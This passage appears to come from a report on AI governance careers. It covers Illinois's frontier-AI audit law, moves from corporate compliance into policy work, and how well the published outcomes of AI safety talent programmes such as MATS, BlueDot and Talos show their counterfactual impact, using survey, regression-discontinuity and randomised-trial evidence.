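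Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must check whether they comply with the state's rules on managing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. A developer that breaks the law's main requirements risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

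Much of this work will be familiar to a bank auditor. The audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff enough power to carry out its safety rules. To check this, an auditor could read the minutes and emails from several past model releases to find out whether the safety lead ever delayed a release or was overruled. That takes experience of how companies work more than knowledge of machine learning.

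But a developer can follow its procedures perfectly and still misjudge how dangerous a model is. Judging the safety tests requires technical specialists. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Experienced auditors will probably work in teams with technical specialists, and those who learn enough about the tests to question a specialist's conclusion will be the most useful.

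Owning shares in an AI developer could be as much of a problem for an auditor as for a government official. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill required the audit report to list everyone who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The law itself may create few audit jobs. If it covered ten developers and each yearly audit took eight people three months, the audits would create only 20 full-time jobs. These figures are invented, but the law covers so few companies that the true number is unlikely to be in the thousands. Developers will also need staff to gather evidence and correct the faults that auditors find, which may create more jobs than the audits themselves. DLA Piper considers it uncertain whether the audits will affect the many companies that build products on these models. If those companies started demanding similar checks from their suppliers,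 ordinary compliance staff would benefit much more.

Congress could still change these requirements. A draft House bill, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. According to DLA Piper, the draft would also require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, so it could replace the Illinois audits with federal ones. President Trump had also threatened to challenge state AI laws in court, but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign by June 2026 that the administration had done so. An accountant or auditor can reasonably prepare for this work by learning how developers test their models, but a 2028 deadline is not reason enough to leave a secure job.

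### From a company to public policy

It is less clear whether working in corporate AI governance helps people get jobs in government or at a think tank. Each of the IAPP's surveys covered a single point in time, so they cannot show how many people later made that move.

Some public employers' requirements suggest that an internal move into AI work would help. New York's policy post under the RAISE Act requires three years in roles involving AI. The insurance manager could gain that experience without changing employer, although the state might not count a privacy job in which AI was only a small part. The European AI Office also accepts lawyers who have advised regulated companies. Someone who has worked inside a company also knows how it can satisfy a rule on paper while changing very little, which is valuable to an investigator.

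However, corporate staff mostly work out how to follow existing rules, whereas a policy adviser has to decide which rules to propose and then get them adopted. Five years assessing recruitment software would teach someone little about legislatures or catastrophic risks, so reviewers at an AI safety organisation might treat them like any other outsider. Pay is another obstacle. The New York post pays at most $160,911, less than the $169,700 median for people in the IAPP's survey who work on both privacy and AI governance.

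Corporate experience is therefore probably more useful for joining a regulator than a think tank. Employees considering a move into policy can take on policy-related work at their company, such as drafting a response to a government consultation, dealing with a regulator's questions or representing the company on a standards committee. They will meet officials through this work, and a published consultation response can also serve as a work sample.

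## What the reported outcomes can and cannot show

Many programmes report how many of their participants went on to relevant work. Horizon, for example, reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into policy and government roles. But a professional who is thinking of resigning to join a programme needs to know how much it would improve their chances of getting such work. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. To estimate this well, an evaluator needs a comparison group of similar people who did not take part.

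### An audit of 17 programmes

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for such comparisons in the published results of 17 programmes, including Horizon, MATS, BlueDot and the European AI governance fellowship Talos. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. An AI tool searched for the figures, and Thomas-Walters checked each one against the live web page.

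| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| Warnings about its methods next to its main figure | 2 |

When programmes discussed their counterfactual effect at all, they relied on participants' own opinions. The audit covered only published material, so a programme that evaluates itself carefully in private would still do badly. It did not cover Successif, TechCongress or High Impact Professionals. High Impact Professionals' multiplier of 16.2 allows for counterfactual effects but depends on the organisation's own estimates of them.

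BlueDot Impact states on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". Thomas-Walters points out that BlueDot does not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain its method. BlueDot also reports more than 10,000 alumni. If the 25% applied to all of them, over 2,500 would have found such roles within six months, but BlueDot says on the same page that "only a few thousand" people in total are working to make AI go well. The figure may therefore cover only recent graduates, or BlueDot may count a wide range of jobs.

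Talos fellows take part in an eight-week reading group and a week of meetings in Brussels, and the best receive paid six-month placements in think tanks, governments or international organisations. Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, an appeal for donations, reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. But Talos does not say whether the 58 include people in temporary placements it was paying for, or how long the others stayed in their jobs.

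Most of the audited programmes mainly serve people early in their careers, and many train researchers. MATS reports that 48% of participants in its winter 2023–24 programme were still studying for a degree. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that most of the field's programmes are designed to select and produce researchers. If a 25-year-old who can take any junior post does well after a programme, that is weak evidence that a former deputy director who needs a senior post would too.

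Talos planned to launch a separate programme in 2026 for people with at least ten years' experience, and put the cost of a 12-month senior placement at €50,000. Its partner organisations had said that a lack of senior people was holding back AI governance in the EU. But one of the main uncertainties Talos listed was whether experienced fellows would achieve more, and sooner, than junior ones.

### Who would have got the job anyway?

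Suppose a lawyer completes a fellowship and then joins a think tank. The fellowship has added someone to the field only if the lawyer would not have entered it otherwise and the think tank would not have hired someone equally good instead. If either condition fails, the programme has, as Thomas-Walters puts it, "moved a person around rather than adding one".

BlueDot Impact once tried to estimate how many of its students would have entered the field anyway. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers 342 people offered places on a course about making AI systems behave as intended. When they were accepted, 18 were working on AI safety. About two years later, BlueDot found 123 doing so more or less full-time, an increase of 105. Of these 105, 85 had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them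 would not be in the field without the course.

Although 36% of the students were later working in the field, BlueDot thought the course had been necessary for at most about 6%. At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £1,200 for each person later working in the field, but about £7,500 for each of the 20 for whom it may have been necessary. BlueDot's estimate could be too high, because someone with no career plan in 2022 might have become interested anyway as AI attracted more attention, or too low, because some of the 85 might have given up without the course.

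An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into research teams for a few weeks, produced a similar estimate. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* looked up 101 people from three camps and found that 21 had published their first work on AI after taking part. After excluding those with earlier research experience in related fields, it judged that the camp had plausibly changed eight people's careers. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, but it is the only external assessment that Thomas-Walters found published in full.

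Both estimates concern introductory programmes for researchers. A placement fellowship could have a much larger effect, because it gives people a job and a referee as well as knowledge. The effect could also be smaller if the fellowship selects people who were already likely to be hired.

Programmes publish even less about whether an employer could have hired someone equally good. One reader of Talos's appeal asked whether its fellows did more to reduce extreme risks from AI than the people employers would otherwise have hired. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours came close to addressing this question. 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it had not otherwise been considering. This is useful evidence, but the organisations might still have found other good candidates.

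Talos's 58 placements illustrate how much these two questions matter. Suppose half of the 58 people would have found similar work without Talos, and employers could have filled 60% of the other 29 posts with someone equally good. Talos would then have added about 12 people to the field (29 × 0.4), or 14% of its 83 alumni, compared with the 70% who were placed. The table shows the net gain under other assumptions.

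| Would have entered anyway | Equally good replacement for 30% of posts | For 60% of posts | For 90% of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the 58 | 30 people | 17 people | 4 people |
| 50% of the 58 | 20 people | 12 people | 3 people |
| 75% of the 58 | 10 people | 6 people | 1 person |

The 58 is the only real figure, and it is compatible with every result in the table. The calculation also simplifies what happens to other candidates. Someone who loses a job to a Talos fellow may take another post in the field, and a fellow who is slightly better than the next candidate adds some value even if the post would have been filled anyway.

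Funders want the field to have more or better staff, so they need to know who would have been hired without the programme. An applicant mainly needs to know whether the programme would help them get a job. A programme could greatly improve its participants' chances by taking jobs from equally good outsiders, which would make it a good choice for an applicant but a poor use of a funder's money.

Employers can probably replace a junior researcher more easily than an experienced manager. Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, while employers reported shortages of senior staff. Employers could provide better evidence on how easily they could replace a hire by recording, for each offer, whom else they considered in the final round and what they would have done if their first choice had not applied. Thomas-Walters also suggests tracking how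 long posts stay vacant and how often employers advertise them again.

### What missing survey replies leave unknown

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies (a 46% response rate). Of those who replied, 78% said they were working on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) or researching it independently. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, of whom about 56 reported doing this work and about 85 did not reply.

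From the survey alone, the true share could be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 alumni who did not reply were doing such work, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were. The range is 54 percentage points wide because 54% of alumni did not reply, so a larger programme with the same response rate would have an equally wide range.

The extremes are unlikely, but people with good news are probably more willing to answer. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the true share would be 57%. According to an unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's selection data, the people who chose to answer a later alumni survey were disproportionately engaged and successful. MATS alumni's replies are therefore better evidence of the most the programme might achieve than of what it usually achieves.

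A survey can be almost useless for estimating an overall rate when few people reply. Arb received 24 replies from 249 former AI Safety Camp participants, and four people said the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment research. That is 17% of those who replied, but the share of all participants could be anywhere from 2% to 92%, depending on how the other 225 would have answered. Arb sensibly gave more weight to the public records of the 101 people it looked up.

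Even if everyone replied, a survey could not show what would have happened without the programme. When the 2024 survey asked about publications, 78% thought it possible or probable that theirs had depended on MATS. The combined figure does not show how many answered "probable", which expresses much more confidence than "possible".

The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is reasonable, but motivation does not guarantee a job, and the experienced professionals who left AI safety after months of unpaid effort were also motivated. When participants in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme were asked what they might have done instead, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% mentioned working on something else at a technology company.

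### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which would use information programmes may already have. If a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, an applicant with 71 is probably much like one with 69, but only the first gets a place. If people just above the cutoff later do noticeably better than people just below it, the programme is the most likely reason.

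The evaluator plots later success against application score, fits a line on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The lines account for the tendency of people with higher scores to do better anyway. Comparing all admitted applicants with all rejected ones would overstate the programme's effect, because the admitted applicants were stronger to begin with.

The method works best when small differences in score mean little. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers, which changed considerably over time. The average change was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who turned out strongest had first been rated below average. Similarly, an analysis of applications to MATS (2026) found that, in three cohorts, information from applications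 explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants. A coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors later rated them.

An evaluator would need each applicant's score, the cutoff, the admission decision and a record of what the applicant did later. Thomas-Walters suggests defining success as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary measure. Evaluators could find much of this on LinkedIn without surveying anyone. Publications are a poor measure for governance, since much of the work is confidential. Some people in security posts also keep their jobs off public websites, so evaluators who rely on a search could wrongly count them as failures.

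Applicants supplied their information to get a place, so a programme should not simply reuse it to study their careers. Thomas-Walters recommends either asking past applicants for consent or carrying out a documented legitimate-interests assessment, which weighs the purpose of the research against people's privacy. The evaluator should replace names with codes and report no individual results. Future application forms could include a consent box. But if many rejected applicants refused consent, the study would have the same problem as a survey with few replies.

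The main statistical difficulty is that few people fall near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters gives cohort sizes of 60 for MATS, 30 for the technical training programme ARENA and 12 to 16 for the research programme LASR Labs. In an invented example, 16 of 40 people just above a cutoff later work in AI governance (40%), compared with 10 of 40 just below it (25%). The 95% confidence interval for this 15-point difference runs from about −5 to 35 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no effect. Even a simple comparison would need about 150 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A regression discontinuity design needs more people because it also has to estimate the two lines.

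Programmes would therefore have to pool their data, which would give a more precise average but make it harder to tell which programmes worked. An average dominated by training for young researchers would also do little to help a civil servant choose a governance fellowship. Pooling several years of data from similar governance programmes would take longer but be more informative, provided the programmes recorded applicants' experience and defined success in the same way.

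Some programmes also have no suitable cutoff. In summer 2026 MATS had about 2,200 applicants and used a combined score to choose roughly 600 for its mentors to consider. The mentors then made their own rankings, and about 120 applicants received offers. Applicants who only just reached the mentors were almost never ranked, so hardly anyone on either side of that cutoff joined the programme, and comparing them would show nothing about its effect. MATS could compare the last people to receive offers with the first on the waiting list, but each mentor ranks by different criteria.

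A commenter who has worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, objected that a camp may admit 15 people mainly for the sake of the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison around the cutoff measures only the effect on the weakest people admitted. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may be true, but a comparison around the cutoff cannot test it. Such a comparison can help a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but is less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

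### Urgency, private evaluations and speed

Ryan Kidd, who works at MATS, defended the lack of published comparisons on several grounds. Kidd expects AI with general human-level abilities within a few years and thinks every cohort matters. Kidd also argued that choosing participants at random could waste the time of the best mentors, who volunteer and insist on selecting people themselves, and that the most important results, such as new organisations, take six to 18 months to appear.

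This is a serious objection to randomising admission, but a much weaker one to studying past applicants. A retrospective study would not change who gets in or require mentors to accept anyone they did not choose. It would take some staff time, but could also save time if it showed that part of the programme was not working.

Even a free programme would do considerable harm if it were ineffective and persuaded someone like the compliance manager in the earlier hypothetical budget to resign. That manager lost $135,000 even in a successful search. Another commenter overlooked such losses in thinking it obvious that the programmes worked and at least did no harm.

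Kidd also reported that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed evaluations of MATS without publishing them, and expected that it had done the same for other large grant recipients. Kidd thought the funder's staff might evaluate AI safety work better than outsiders who did not understand the research. Critics replied that choosing the best available grant is different from measuring a programme's effects, and that publication would let other donors and applicants check the reasoning. The private evaluations may well have influenced funding decisions for good reasons, but experienced professionals cannot use them to choose between programmes.

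According to Kidd, AI Safety Camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. This may partly explain why Thomas-Walters found less published detail from richer organisations, although MATS is well funded and publishes more than most.

The strongest reply is that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, including people who would eventually have entered anyway. In its 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters accepted that speed was valuable and pointed out that an evaluator could measure it by comparing how long admitted and rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

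The Talos example shows how much a programme might add by helping people enter the field sooner. Suppose the 29 people who would have entered anyway did so six months earlier and, as before, that employers could have filled 60% of their posts with equally good people. The gain from speed is about six years of work (29 × 0.5 × 0.4). The 12 additional people would contribute about 35 years of work if they each stayed for three years. Under these assumptions, speed is a useful benefit, but most of the value comes from people who would not otherwise have entered. Speed would matter more if the programme saved people more than six months, or if work done in the next year were much more important than work done later.

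Programmes may also save employers time by screening applicants. A small think tank that trusts Talos's selection can interview five fellows instead of reading hundreds of applications. Thomas-Walters agreed that this could be valuable even if the programme added nobody to the field, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have taken them to find the same person.

ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment, including its response rate and full costs, that it had previously used only in a funding application. It also said it would aim to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants. A sceptical reader warned that a programme could run such a comparison privately and release it only if the result was good. To prevent this, Thomas-Walters recommends publishing the measures and method before anyone sees the data. Ideally, the person who records the outcomes should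 not know who took part.

### A randomised trial of career changers

*Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) is an example of stronger evidence. Athey and Palikot studied two free programmes run by Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women move into technology jobs from other careers. Both programmes had more suitable applicants than places, so the researchers could allocate places at random.

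In the Mentoring programme, a woman working in technology met one participant about once a week for four months to help with the job search. The two might practise interviews, improve a CV, review code or discuss unwritten rules of recruitment, depending on what the participant needed. Each mentor chose two applicants she was willing to help, and a random draw decided which of them got the place. The analysis covered 152 women who got a mentor and 147 who did not.

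The Challenges programme cost about $15 per person. Participants completed six small projects over about three months, with feedback from practitioners, and finished with a piece of work to show employers, such as a design for a mobile app. The researchers compared 183 women who were offered a place with 225 who were not. The results include every woman offered a place, even those who never submitted a project.

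| Share with a technology job | Mentoring | No mentor | Challenges | No place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months after the programme | 42% | 29% | 28% | 20% |
| Twelve months after the programme | 61% | 46% | 38% | 27% |

After four months, Mentoring had raised the chance of having a technology job by 13 percentage points (standard error 5) and Challenges by 9 points (standard error 4). The effects had not faded after a year. In a later version of the paper, Athey and Palikot put the effects at 15 and 11 points. Neither programme had a statistically significant effect on the chance of finding a new job of any kind. Participants apparently found jobs at about the same rate as non-participants, but more of their jobs were in technology.

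The trial also shows how a simple comparison can overstate a programme's effect. Mentors tended to choose women who were likely to succeed without them. Among applicants whom no mentor chose and some who applied too late for Challenges, only 15% had a technology job after four months. Comparing the mentored women with this group would put Mentoring's effect at 27 percentage points, about twice the true figure. The random draw avoided this bias because mentors had chosen the women in both groups.

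In the Challenges trial, LinkedIn provided results for 384 of the 408 women a year after the programme, while only 129 answered the outcome survey. This supports Thomas-Walters's view that evaluators can follow rejected applicants cheaply, at least in occupations where people keep public profiles.

Among women with more than five years' work experience, Mentoring raised the chance of getting a technology job within a year by about 14 percentage points, while Challenges raised it by only two. Among those with less experience, Mentoring raised it by about one point and Challenges by 14. Mothers gained 29 points from Mentoring, compared with seven for women without children. Mentors who had managed people or worked in technology for more than five years were much more effective than others.

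Athey and Palikot suggest that experienced mentors helped through their professional contacts, while a portfolio was most useful to people with little else on their CVs. If the same holds in AI governance, regular help from a senior insider would benefit a former civil servant more than another practice project would. But the subgroups are small, and the researchers compared many of them, so the differences between them are less certain than the average effects.

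There is reason to doubt that effects this large would carry over to AI governance. The women averaged about seven years of work experience, which 80,000 Hours would call mid-career, but Dare IT had selected people who already had relevant technical skills and were looking for fairly junior jobs. Poland's technology sector employed about 250,000 people and was growing quickly. A lawyer seeking one of a few senior policy posts has far fewer employers to apply to, and a mentor cannot remove a citizenship requirement or create a vacancy.

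Because there are few posts, it also matters more whether participants take jobs that other applicants would have got. The trial measured how much the programmes helped their participants, but not this effect on others. In a large, growing industry, a few hundred participants probably make little difference to everyone else. But if 20 mentored lawyers compete for five policy posts, the five who succeed may displace five other applicants.

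The trial's method is easier to transfer than its results. Like those at MATS, Dare IT's mentors were volunteers who chose whom to help, but the trial could still draw at random because each mentor named two acceptable people. Talos could ask the hosts of its senior placements to do the same. At 25 placements a year, Talos would need about six years to match the size of the Mentoring trial, so governance fellowships would probably have to run such a trial together.
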